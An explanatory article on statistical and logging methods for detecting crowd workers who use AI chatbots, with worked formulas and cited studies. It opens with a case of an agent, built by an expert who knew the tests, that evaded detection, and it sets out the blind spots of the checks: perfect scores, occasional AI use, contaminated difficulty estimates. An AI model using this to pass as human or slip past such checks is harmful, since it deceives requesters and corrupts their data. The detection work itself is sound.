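Agents are much harder to catch when their builders know the tests. Zhang and colleagues caught all the agents that six experts had designed without seeing the survey. They never caught the agent built by a seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while respondents earned $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, doubt that cost will remain a deterrent, because running agents keeps getting cheaper. Cost is also a weaker deterrent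 for well-paid work, since a $6 agent that loses money on a $1 survey might be worth running for an hour of expert annotation.

### Consent, privacy and honest reasons to paste

Logging is easy to set up, but someone has to interpret the logs, and workers have to know about them. Xu and Malkin told respondents in the consent form that they would record internet addresses, what respondents typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. They described the study as being about attitudes to technology and survey participation, and they paid everyone in full, including anyone who came under suspicion. A requester can likewise disclose what a script records and why without publishing the thresholds that trigger a flag. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to tell people what personal data they collect, why they collect it and how long they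 will keep it. It sets stricter conditions for biometric data used to identify someone.

Typing data can help identify a person. Hao and Fauss describe a study of 3,110 people who had taken a writing test twice, in which a classifier judged whether the same person had typed two essays. When the threshold was set so that false matches and missed matches were equally common, each error rate was 4.7%. At that rate, comparing one worker's typing with that of 1,000 others would produce about 47 false matches. That is too many to identify anyone by typing alone, but the classifier would rule out most of the others, so the logs aren't anonymous. They may also reveal something about a person's health, since researchers study how typing speed relates to physical and mental functioning. Many checks don't need this much detail. Measuring how much of the text was typed requires only character counts,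 and studying pauses requires the times of key presses but not which keys were pressed. A requester can also restrict logging to the task's own text boxes and delete the data once any dispute is over.

Autocomplete and swipe keyboards on phones enter whole words at a time, so a requester should compare phone users with other phone users. In *Functional and cognitive correlates of typing speed*, which used a large American panel, 45% of the typing tests analyzed came from smartphones.

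Honest workers also have good reasons to paste. Some write in another program because they worry the page will time out. Others draft in their first language and translate, or dictate into software that inserts a finished paragraph. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) gives translation as an example of innocent AI use, though a strict ban may still forbid it. Xu and Malkin think drafting elsewhere is uncommon, which is plausible for survey answers with a median length of 12 words but much less so for peer reviews. Scientists often write reviews offline over several days, so a conference that flagged pasted reviews would probably flag most of its reviewers.

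Requesters can avoid some of these mistakes by telling workers in advance whether they may draft elsewhere and giving them a box to explain any pasted text. Blocking pasting shuts out some users of assistive software. Researchers have misjudged suspicious data before. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2022 paper attributed more than 97% of its questionnaire responses to bots, and later papers argued that most such poor responses come from people.

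Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect requesters to turn to webcams and eye trackers, which would be harder to fool than typing logs. They warn that the people most likely to refuse include undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry. Requiring such checks may ensure that answers come from people, but it may also narrow the range of people who take part.

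## Checking whether a worker's right and wrong answers form a human pattern

A worker who reads a chatbot's choice off a phone and clicks the same option leaves an ordinary typing and browsing log. The choices may still look odd, because language models don't always struggle with the same questions as people. Someone who can solve the hardest tasks in a set can usually solve the easy ones too, so a worker who solves the hardest tasks but misses easy ones is worth a closer look. This check needs tasks with known right answers, which a requester can mix in with the ordinary ones.

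### Counting answers that are out of order

Suppose a worker does ten such tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest by the share of people who answer each one correctly. A 1 stands for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. A Guttman error, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, is a pair of tasks in which the worker gets the easier one wrong and the harder one right. Two workers with six right answers each can have very different counts:

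- 1111101000 has one error, because the worker missed the sixth task and solved the seventh.
- 0001111110 has 18 errors, because each of the three easy tasks the worker missed forms a pair with each of the six harder ones they solved.

The highest possible count depends on the score. With r right answers out of L tasks it is r × (L − r), which is 6 × 4 = 24 here. The normalised version divides by that maximum:

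G* = G / (r × (L − r))

G is the number of errors, so the two workers score 0.04 and 0.75. Without this step, a requester could not compare workers with different scores, because someone with nine right answers out of ten can have at most nine errors, however strange their one wrong answer is.

G* treats all errors alike, although missing a task that 98% of people solve is much stranger than missing one that 60% solve. U3, another statistic, gives more weight to errors on very easy and very hard tasks, as Ranger and colleagues explain. Each task gets a weight w = ln(π / (1 − π)), where π is the share of people who solve it. Then

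U3 = (W_easiest − W) / (W_easiest − W_hardest)

W is the sum of the weights of the tasks the worker got right. W_easiest is what the sum would be if they had solved the r easiest tasks instead, and W_hardest is the sum for the r hardest. U3 therefore runs from 0, when the worker solved the r easiest tasks, to 1, when they solved the r hardest.

Suppose 98%, 92%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55%, 50%, 45%, 30% and 20% of people solve the ten tasks, respectively. The two workers' U3 values are then 0.02 and 0.80, close to their G* values. The weights matter more for the patterns 0111111000 and 1111000110. Both have six right answers and six Guttman errors, so G* is 0.25 for both, but U3 is 0.35 for the worker who missed the easiest task and 0.15 for the other. ZU3 rescales U3 so that, among honest people with the same score, its values should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

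### Measuring how unlikely the pattern is

G* and U3 need only the share of people who solve each task. The lz statistic uses the item response model to work out how likely this particular worker was to answer each task correctly, and then compares their whole pattern with what the model predicts:

lz = Σ (X − P) w / √(Σ w² P (1 − P))

The sums run over the tasks. X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is the worker's probability of a right answer, and w is now ln(P / (1 − P)). Low values of lz are suspicious, while for G* and U3 high values are. If the ten percentages above are the worker's own probabilities, lz is 1.1 for 1111101000 and −5.4 for 0001111110. On a long test, about 5% of honest workers would score below −1.64, but with ten tasks that threshold is rough.

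The formula assumes that the requester knows the worker's ability. In practice they estimate it from the same answers, and the estimate moves towards whatever the worker did, which makes the pattern look more ordinary than it is. The corrected statistic, lz*, allows for this by shrinking the denominator. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives a simple form of the correction, which Tom Snijders first proposed in 2001:

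lz* = Σ (X − P) w / √(Σ w² P (1 − P) − V (Σ P′ w)²)

V is the sampling variance of the ability estimate, and P′ is how fast the probability of a right answer rises with ability. The correction is small for the ten tasks above, changing −5.4 to −5.5, but large when most tasks are easy for the worker. Suppose a worker has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of a long set of tasks and a 70% chance on the rest, with a discrimination of 1 throughout. An honest worker's lz has a standard deviation of 0.55, so the −1.64 threshold flags about 0.1% of honest workers instead of the intended 5%, and the requester would miss many odd patterns. The correction therefore matters for tasks that check annotators' quality, which are often easy.

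On short tests, even the corrected statistic, lz*, can flag slightly too many honest people. Sinharay simulated honest candidates and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. With 12 questions, a common version of lz* flagged 1.7%. A version that used a different ability estimate and dropped an unnecessary adjustment to the mean flagged 1.2%. With 72 questions, the rates were 1.3% and 1.1%.

A requester can't tell from these statistics why a pattern is odd. *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* uses the same Guttman-based indices to look for carelessness, guessing and cheating, and *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* describes U3 as best at detecting inattention. Uneven knowledge also produces odd patterns, as when a nurse who labels general-knowledge questions may solve the hardest medical ones and miss easy ones about football. Sinharay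 recommends using person-fit statistics alongside other evidence, such as video or a follow-up interview, and never as proof of fraud by themselves.

### The first test on ChatGPT

Sorenson and Hanson (2024), in *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, compared students' answers to nearly 1,000 questions from past university exams with those of an early chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot scored about as well as a student would, but it sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard one right, according to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* (2024).

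They used the Rasch model, an item response model in which every item has the same discrimination, and a person-fit statistic called outfit. *TopicResponse* (2016), a study of online courses, gives the standardised residual on which outfit depends:

z = (X − P) / √(P (1 − P))

Outfit is the average of the squared residuals and should be about 1 for an honest person. A wrong answer to a question the person had a 98% chance of getting right contributes 49 to the sum, so one careless slip in ten questions raises outfit by almost 5.

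Outfit alone did not single out ChatGPT. After Sorenson and Hanson fixed the ability scale using the questions that most students got right and refitted the model, ChatGPT stood out much more clearly. With a threshold low enough to catch every ChatGPT attempt, the false positive rate was below 10% on most of the 20 exams. The AUC was above 0.9 on nearly all of them. The university's announcement describes the false positive rate as almost zero, which is far lower than these figures support.

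Hanson told Inside Higher Ed that the method was probably not worth the effort for an individual teacher, who would have to run the answers through the program six times. He thought testing companies with large datasets might find it more practical. The result may no longer apply, since later models may rarely make the errors on easy questions that made ChatGPT 3.5 detectable.

### Three later chatbots

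Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, tested the person-fit statistics G, G*, U3 and ZU3 on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and a 20-question section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Each chatbot answered each test 20 times, in separate sessions. The researchers then mixed one chatbot's 20 answer sheets with those of 380 people, so that 5% of the sheets came from the chatbot.

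The chatbots' patterns were more irregular than people's on all four statistics and both tests, with p-values far below 0.001. This shows that the two groups differ on average, but not how likely the method is to catch an AI user or wrongly accuse an honest person. The study doesn't report those error rates.

If ties are ignored, the published test statistics imply an AUC of roughly 0.95 or higher for the chemistry test but only 0.79 to 0.89 for the entrance exam. On the entrance exam, the comparison of Guttman error counts between ChatGPT and honest people had a p-value of about one in ten million, yet it corresponds to an AUC of 0.86. At that AUC, if both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of honest people would catch only 21% of the ChatGPT sheets. These estimates may overstate the method's accuracy, because 20 runs of one chatbot with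 one prompt resemble each other more than the answers of 20 people using different models and prompts would.

The chatbots also differed from one another, though not on every statistic. ChatGPT was the most distinctive on the chemistry test and Gemini on the entrance exam. A threshold that a requester sets using one model may therefore work badly on workers who use another.

### When many workers use AI

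Strugatski and Alexandron repeated the comparison at contamination rates of 10% and 25%. At 10%, nearly all the differences remained significant, except ZU3 for Gemini. At 25%, most disappeared. ZU3 no longer distinguished any chatbot from people on either test. The plain count of Guttman errors held up best and still distinguished ChatGPT from people on both tests.

Some of this decline comes from the shrinking sample. The researchers kept the 20 chatbot sheets but reduced the number of people from 380 to 180 and then to 60, which makes any difference harder to establish. But the average gap between people and ChatGPT also narrowed, for a reason that would apply to a dataset of any size. The statistics depend on which tasks count as easy, and that is determined partly from the AI users' own answers.

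Suppose 90% of people solve task A and 40% solve task B, while a chatbot always misses A and always solves B.

| Share of workers who copy the chatbot | Solve task A | Solve task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% |
| 10% | 81% | 46% |
| 25% | 68% | 55% |
| One third | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 45% | 70% |

Once more than a third of the workers copy the chatbot, task B looks easier than task A. A worker who misses A and solves B then no longer makes a Guttman error. An honest worker who solves A and misses B now makes one, so the check would begin to flag people for a normal human pattern of answers. A requester can prevent this by estimating the difficulties from the answers of supervised workers, or from answers that predate chatbots, and keeping those estimates fixed when scoring everyone else.

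### Choosing tasks that separate people from models

Most tasks can't help distinguish people from models because both do equally well on them. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a family of methods for finding the exceptions. Test designers developed it to detect unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem whose complicated wording disadvantages people who are still learning the language. They compare people of equal overall ability from two groups and check whether one group does better on a particular question. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) used DIF to compare people with chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*.

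Their preferred method fits a logistic regression to each task:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

P is the probability of a right answer. R is the rest score, the number of right answers on all the other tasks, used as a measure of ability. G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. β₂ measures an advantage for chatbots that is the same at every level of ability, and β₃ measures an advantage that changes with ability.

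If β₀ = −3, β₁ = 0.2, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 0, a person who got 15 of the other tasks right has a 50% chance of getting this one right, and a chatbot with the same rest score has an 88% chance. If β₃ were −0.1 instead, the chatbot's chance would fall to 62%, and at a rest score of 20 it would have no advantage over a person with the same score.

The researchers flagged a task if the group terms were statistically significant and raised McFadden's R², a measure of model fit, by at least 0.035. The second condition matters because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large sample.

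They ran six chatbots 20 times each on the same chemistry test and on 40 questions from the entrance exam. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 and 4.5 Sonnet. The table shows four of the chemistry questions they flagged, with two chemistry experts' explanations of what each requires.

| Question | What it demands | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
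|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Following a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 6 | Reading an incomplete diagram of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | Noticing what a phrase about gas volumes implies | 78% | 37% |

Chatbots did better on questions where a formal rule leads to the answer and students often have a common misconception. Students did better on questions with diagrams, subtle wording and some long calculations. The experts looked only at flagged questions, though, so other questions with diagrams or subtle wording might not distinguish students from chatbots.

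### Testing the choice with placebo data

A method that compares many tasks will flag some by chance. To measure how often, Zeinfeld and colleagues created 50 placebo datasets for each test, replacing the chatbots with a random sample of people, so that any flag had to be false. The logistic regression flagged no entrance-exam questions in any of the 50 datasets. A simpler method, Mantel–Haenszel, compares the groups within bands of similar scores. It raised false flags on many questions in both tests.

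The logistic regression also wrongly flagged three chemistry questions, each in 8 to 11 of the 50 placebo datasets. People's results on these questions barely correlated with their scores on the rest of the questions (item–total correlations of 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). When those scores don't predict who will solve a question, random differences between groups can look like DIF.

Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions with an item–total correlation of at least 0.2, a common standard in test design. They chose this rule after seeing which questions failed, so although the chemistry questions that met it were stable, it still needs to be tried on other tests. Also, a question with no false flags in 50 datasets could still have a false positive rate of up to about 6%.

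A requester could apply the method to annotation tasks in these steps:

1. Collect answers from supervised workers, or use answers from before chatbots were common.
2. Give the same tasks to several current models, many times each and with different prompts.
3. Drop tasks whose item–total correlation among people is below 0.2.
4. Fit the regression to the remaining tasks and keep those with a large difference.
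5. Repeat the analysis on placebo datasets and drop any task that it flags often.
6. Measure sensitivity and the false positive rate on new workers and new model answers.

The last step is necessary because choosing the tasks with the largest gaps exaggerates those gaps. It also turns a finding about tasks into a check on people, which Zeinfeld and colleagues did not attempt.

A requester can combine the chosen tasks by comparing how likely the worker's answers are for a person and for a model. Sinharay notes that a test aimed at one specific kind of irregularity can be more sensitive than a general statistic such as lz*. Suppose a worker solves questions 16 and 17 and misses questions 6 and 15. Based on the students' rates, the probability of this pattern is 0.43 × 0.48 × 0.08 × 0.22, or about 0.4%. Based on the chatbots' rates, it is 0.92 × 0.98 × 0.52 × 0.63, or about 30%, which is 80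 times as high. That ratio is too high to rely on, because multiplying the rates assumes that the answers are independent. A student with poor eyesight might miss several diagrams for that one reason, and a chatbot that solves one calculation may solve them all.

### Perfect scores and better models

A worker who gets everything right makes no Guttman errors. The maximum possible count for that score is also zero, so G* and U3 become 0/0, and the usual ability estimate behind lz* is infinite. These statistics therefore cannot distinguish an expert from someone who copied an excellent model's answers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of protecting exercises against AI, likewise rejects perfect scores as evidence because a well-prepared student can earn one.

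Guttman errors are also weak evidence when a worker's score is nearly perfect. Someone with 19 right answers out of 20 has 19 Guttman errors if they missed the easiest task and none if they missed the hardest. The count depends entirely on which task they missed, and honest people sometimes slip on an easy one.

The problem grows as models improve. In Zeinfeld and colleagues' study, the chatbots' scores fell into two clusters, with the newer models in the higher one. The researchers caution that these models' training data may have included the questions, but a worker who copies from them gets the right answers either way. The clusters also make the averages for individual questions hard to interpret. The chatbots' 48% on question 6 could mean that every model was right about half the time, or that the newer ones nearly always solved it and the older ones nearly always failed. In the second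 case, the question would no longer help detect workers who use a newer model.

Very strong models also make it harder to find new diagnostic tasks. DIF compares people and chatbots of equal ability, and Zeinfeld and colleagues removed people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. If every chatbot scored nearly 100%, only the few highest-scoring people would remain for comparison.

A model can also go undetected if it makes mistakes on the same tasks as people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, although this varies widely between subjects. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, the 18 models were closest to people in reading comprehension. On one set of intermediate English reading questions, the correlation between a model's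 confidence in the right answer and the share of learners who chose it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, some models were more confident on the harder questions, which is the kind of reversal that person-fit statistics detect. Much annotation consists of reading and judging text, so it may resemble reading comprehension, where models are hardest to tell apart from people.

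Diagnostic tasks therefore stop working over time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns exams that permit AI, recommends showing before use that the AI alone does not pass, and fixing the version of the AI that candidates use. A requester who bans AI can test the task this way but can't fix the version, since workers choose their own chatbot and may switch as soon as a new one comes out. Requesters would have to retest their tasks after every major release and keep them secret, because published tasks can end up in a model's training data.

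### Short sets of tasks and occasional AI use

Strugatski and Alexandron give 20 items as the usual minimum for person-fit statistics, because unusual patterns are hard to detect in shorter tests. If one task in ten has a known answer, a worker must complete 200 tasks before the requester can run the check. Many survey respondents and peer reviewers would never complete that many. The requester also needs enough other people's answers to know how hard each task is, so the check can't be used on tasks that only three to five annotators see.

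The studies above compared people with chatbots that answered everything. A worker who uses AI on only some tasks will produce a different pattern, depending on which tasks they choose. For example, a worker might get 1111110000 unaided. If they ask a capable chatbot about only the last four tasks, they may get all ten right, with no misfit. If the chatbot solves only the first two of those four, the pattern is 1111111100, which also has no misfit. Asking for help only when stuck is a natural way to use AI, and it makes the worker look more able.

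Someone who asks a chatbot about random tasks to save time would show only faint traces of its odd mistakes. If they use it for a quarter of the tasks, their pattern will differ from an honest worker's, on average, by about a quarter as much as if they had used it for all of them. The method in *Fighting Fire with Fire* is likewise not meant to detect people who use AI for a few isolated questions, or who check its answers and overrule the wrong ones.

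Honest workers can have irregular patterns for reasons a requester cannot see. Strugatski and Alexandron mention learning disabilities, which may make a supposedly easy task hard for one person. Comparing a worker's results with their own results under supervision would help distinguish a stable personal pattern from a sudden change.

### Subjective labels

Preference labels and opinions have no right answers, but a requester can still ask whether someone's ratings follow a human pattern. The many-facet Rasch model replaces ability with the rater's severity:

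ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater chooses category k, such as "strongly agree", and P_(k−1) is the probability that they choose the category just below it. If the task is to judge hate speech, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on the question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach category k. A rater with a high α needs more convincing before they call something hateful. With θ = 1 and δ = τ_k = 0, a rater choosing between these two categories picks the higher one 62% of the time if α = 0.5 and 82% of the time if α = −0.5.

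Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted this model to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, and had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate some of the same comments. All nine models called content hateful more readily than the median human rater. Half of all human raters do too, so this tendency cannot identify a worker who copies a model. Across a larger set of 33 models, severity (reluctance to call content hateful) tended to rise with general capability, so stronger models may move closer to the human median.

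The pattern across questions is more promising. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question to measure whether the model is stricter or more lenient on that question than its overall severity predicts. Thirty of the 90 terms were statistically significant. Every model was more lenient than expected in applying the general label "hate speech", and most were stricter about saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The researchers found that models interpret the questions about extreme content more literally than people do.

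A requester could look for workers who share this profile, but would need many ratings from each. With 20 yes-or-no ratings on one question, the standard error of a worker's term is at least 0.45, so only a shift of about 0.9 or more would stand out, which multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.4. The profile also depends on the prompt. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly stricter, and a requester doesn't know how a worker put the questions to a chatbot.

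Model ratings can be too regular. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had an open OpenAI model answer 14 questions about digital skills in the role of 1,300 different Korean adults, and compared its answers with those of 6,245 real people. They measured fit with infit, a statistic similar to outfit that gives less weight to isolated surprises and should also be about 1. On 12 of the 14 questions, infit for the OpenAI model's answers was below 0.70, meaning that they were more predictable than the Rasch model implies. A check that looks only for erratic answers would miss a worker who submitted answers like these.

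Flagging people for answering too predictably would help only if honest people rarely answered that predictably. If, say, 40% of copied answer sheets and 35% of honest ones had an infit below 0.70, a flag at that cutoff would be almost no evidence of AI use.

The model also chose the lowest category far less often than people did, in 0.2% to 0.3% of its answers, depending on the set of questions, compared with 14% to 22% of theirs. Among people aged 60 and over with no more than primary education, 86% gave the lowest answer to every computer question, while none of the model's characters with that background did. A dataset with hardly any lowest answers is therefore a reason to suspect AI use in the group, although a single worker who never gives one may be good with computers.

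For comparisons of chatbot replies, a requester can use supervised workers' votes in place of right answers. The majority's choice counts as right, and a comparison counts as easy if almost everyone agrees on it. A worker who sides with the majority when the vote is 55 to 45 but opposes it when the vote is 95 to 5 makes the equivalent of a Guttman error. Counting these errors would wrongly flag honest people with unusual tastes, and it would miss a chatbot that always follows the majority, just as the original method misses one that gets every answer right.

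The requester can also plant comparisons that do have a right answer, for example by inserting a factual mistake into one of two otherwise equal replies. Person-fit statistics then work as they do on an exam, provided the requester can still find mistakes that people notice and current models overlook.

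## Checking whether answers match another worker or a model too closely

A worker's pattern of right and wrong answers can look ordinary for a human and still be almost identical to someone else's. Testing organisations catch candidates who copied from a neighbour by using answer-similarity indices, which test whether two people gave the same answers more often than they would if they had worked independently. A requester can use these indices to compare workers with each other or with a language model.

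### Shared mistakes

Suppose 80% of honest workers answer a four-option question correctly, and 12%, 5% and 3% choose the three wrong options. A copier always matches the source. If the source chose the right answer, an honest worker would match it 80% of the time, so a match is only 1.25 times as likely from a copier. If the source chose the rarest wrong option, a match is 33 times as likely from a copier. For the most common wrong option, the factor is 8. Ten shared right answers on questions like this one multiply to a factor of 9, so they are weaker evidence of copying than one shared rare mistake.

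An error-similarity test uses only the questions that both workers got wrong. Suppose two workers both missed 12 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them. If honest workers who both miss a question choose the same wrong option 40% of the time, the chance of ten or more matches is 0.003. Assuming that workers choose all three wrong options equally often would lower the rate to 33% and the chance to 0.0005, which would exaggerate the evidence.

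*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's errors with Claude's without making that assumption, because models favour some option positions over others. It shuffles the wrong answers, keeping the number of times each model gave each one, and counts the matches that arise by chance. A requester could do the same with workers' answers, but when both people are usually right, there are few wrong answers to compare. The two best-known indices therefore use every answer.

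### Wollack's omega

Omega (ω), which James Wollack introduced in 1997, treats one person as the possible source and the other as the possible copier. It needs the probability that an honest worker would choose each option, not just the right one. The nominal response model, an extension of the item response model, provides this:

P(option v) = exp(ξ_v + λ_v θ) / Σ_h exp(ξ_h + λ_h θ)

θ is the worker's ability, ξ (xi) reflects how popular the option is, and λ (lambda) is how its popularity changes with ability. The sum runs over all the options. The requester then takes these steps:

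1. For each task, find π, the probability that this worker would honestly choose the option the source chose.
2. Add up the π values to get the expected number of matches.
3. Count the actual matches, M.
4. Calculate ω = (M − Σπ) / √(Σ π(1 − π)).
5. Compare ω with a standard normal distribution.

Thompson's *Wollack Omega* gives a default ω threshold of 3.09, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.001. Every match counts as one, so a match on a task with π = 0.80 adds 0.20 to the gap between actual and expected matches, while a match on a task with π = 0.03 adds 0.97. Rare shared mistakes therefore raise ω most.

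### The generalized binomial test

Van der Linden and Sotaridona introduced the generalized binomial test in 2006, in *Detecting Answer Copying When the Regular Response Process Follows a Known Response Model*. Its usual form doesn't require deciding who copied from whom. The match probability is the chance that both people choose the same option, whichever one that is:

π = Σ_v P_A(v) × P_B(v)

Suppose worker A would choose three options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and worker B with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then π = 0.35 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.44. With B as the source, omega would use A's probability of choosing the option B chose, which is 0.7 for the first option and 0.2 for the second.

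The test then calculates the exact chance of each number of matches instead of relying on the normal distribution. For three tasks with match probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the chance of three matches is 0.24 and the chance of exactly two is 0.46, so the p-value for two or more is 0.70. For longer sets, a computer adds one task at a time:

f_j(m) = π_j f_(j−1)(m − 1) + (1 − π_j) f_(j−1)(m)

Here f_j(m) is the chance of m matches after j tasks. The p-value is the sum of f_j(m) after the last task, for every m from the observed number of matches upwards.

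If the requester has recorded only whether answers were right or wrong, π becomes P_A P_B + (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B), where each P is the chance of a right answer. Peng uses this version in *Comparing Clustering Methods in Group-level Test Collusion Detection*. Because this version counts any two wrong answers as a match, it can't detect when people chose the same wrong option. Two free packages for the statistical language R, *aberrance* and Zopluoglu's *CopyDetect*, calculate both ω and the generalized binomial test.

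### Testing every pair or one model

Suppose two workers complete the same 40 tasks, each with a match probability of 0.55. The expected number of matches is 22, but they match on 34. The variance is 40 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 9.9, so the standardised value is (34 − 22)/√9.9 = 3.8. The exact binomial probability of 34 or more matches is about 0.00006.

That would be strong evidence if the requester had already suspected these two workers. But if the requester found them by searching all 500 workers in the project, there were 124,750 pairs to test. The Bonferroni correction, which is slightly stricter than Šidák's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0000004, so the pair is not flagged.

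Suppose the requester compares each worker only with one model's reference answers. This takes 500 tests and the threshold is 0.0001, so the requester flags a worker who matches the model on 34 of the 40 tasks.

| Comparison | Tests | Threshold | Matches needed out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of workers | 124,750 | 0.0000004 | 37 |
| Each worker with one model | 500 | 0.0001 | 34 |
| Each worker with five models | 2,500 | 0.00002 | 35 |

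Comparing workers with a model rather than with each other also avoids a second source of random variation. Suppose each task has two options and workers who use the model match its reference answers 90% of the time, because it sometimes gives them a different answer. Each of these workers has a 90% chance of reaching 34 matches with the model. If their departures from the reference answers are independent, two of these workers match each other on only 82% of tasks and have about a 5% chance of reaching 37 matches.

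*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) uses a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The requester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than (rank/m) × 0.05, and flags every pair up to that point. In the example, a pair with a p-value of 0.00006 would be flagged if about 150 pairs had p-values at least that small. Eighteen workers who copied the same model would form 153 pairs. But the limit on false flags is guaranteed only if the tests on honest pairs are independent, and tests on pairs that share a worker are not.

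### Strangers who look like colluders

Those 18 workers may never have met. When two candidates in an exam hall give improbably similar answers, it suggests that one saw the other's paper, but two annotators on different continents can match just as closely by asking the same chatbot. A requester who finds such a pair should therefore not accuse them of working together.

Two workers who give the same wrong answers may have used different chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models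 had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

These comparisons show that models share mistakes, but not that they do so more than people, who also favour the same tempting wrong options. A requester would need to know how often people share mistakes on the same questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which studies tasks closer to annotation, does include human labels. When models rated text against written criteria, they agreed with each other more than with people. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

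A requester can help separate the explanations by including several models' answers in the comparison as if they were extra workers. If two workers match a model as closely as they match each other, they plausibly used the same chatbot. If they match each other far more closely than either matches any model, they may have shared answers, one person may be running both accounts, or both may have used a model the requester did not include.

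### Error rates on exams

Romero and colleagues measured false positives with data from 12 school exams that Colombia held in 2009. For each exam, they drew 100,000 pairs of pupils who had sat in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. At a threshold meant to flag one pair in 1,000, ω flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 pairs per 1,000, and a version that worked like the generalized binomial test flagged between 0.4 and 1.2.

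Both rates are close to the target, but the rate depended on the formula. When the researchers kept ω's match probabilities but replaced the normal distribution with the exact one, the rate rose to between 1.3 and 1.6. The exact distribution is exact only if the match probabilities are right, and the researchers had to estimate them. They then made some pupils' answers identical to their partners'. Of the versions that kept false positives under control, ω detected the most copying.

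On the real exams, ω generally flagged fewer pairs in rooms that government staff supervised. It also flagged far fewer in October, when pupils in the same room took different subjects at the same time, than in May, when they all took the same one. Both results are consistent with ω detecting copying, though each comparison involved different schools. Colombia's testing agency did not use such flags to accuse individuals. If more than 60% of the pupils in a room came under suspicion, everyone there retook the exam under stricter supervision.

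The number and type of questions make a large difference. In *Question-Score Identity Detection (Q-SID)*, Yan, Li and Biggin (2024) count how often two students received exactly the same mark on a question. They tested this on two unsupervised exams, where they had identified 50 colluders from their written answers, and on 36 supervised exams with 10,816 students whom they assumed to be honest. The method found 44 of the 50 colluders in at least one exam, with a false positive rate of 0.56%. The 88% sensitivity is probably optimistic, because they had set the thresholds using the same two unsupervised exams.

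Yan and colleagues detected 80% of the colluders in one exam when they used all 83 questions, 55% when they used 60, and 10% when they used 20 chosen at random. They detected 56% with the 50 questions on which marks varied most, but 7% with the 50 on which marks varied least.

Their method also assumes that colluding groups are small, which is a safer assumption for classmates than for workers using chatbots. Good students naturally match each other often, so the method compares each student's closest match with that student's median match across the class. If more than half of a workforce copied the same model, a copier's median match would be with another copier, and the closest match would no longer stand out.

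### Screening first and looking for groups

A requester can screen workers first and so compare fewer pairs. Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, simulated a 30-question test with 150 candidates, some of whom copied 10%, 40% or 60% of a neighbour's answers. They screened candidates with a person-fit statistic (lz or lz*) or with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They used the divergence to compare estimates of a candidate's ability with and without cheating. They then tested only the flagged candidates against their neighbours.

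In the condition where ω alone did best, it wrongly flagged about 1.9% of candidates. Screening with lz reduced this to 1%, with lz* to 0.7%, and with the divergence to almost zero. Running the generalized binomial test after the divergence screen gave the fewest false flags and the highest sensitivity. The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret, because a screen can only remove people from the second test. The gain may come from how the study selected and counted pairs.

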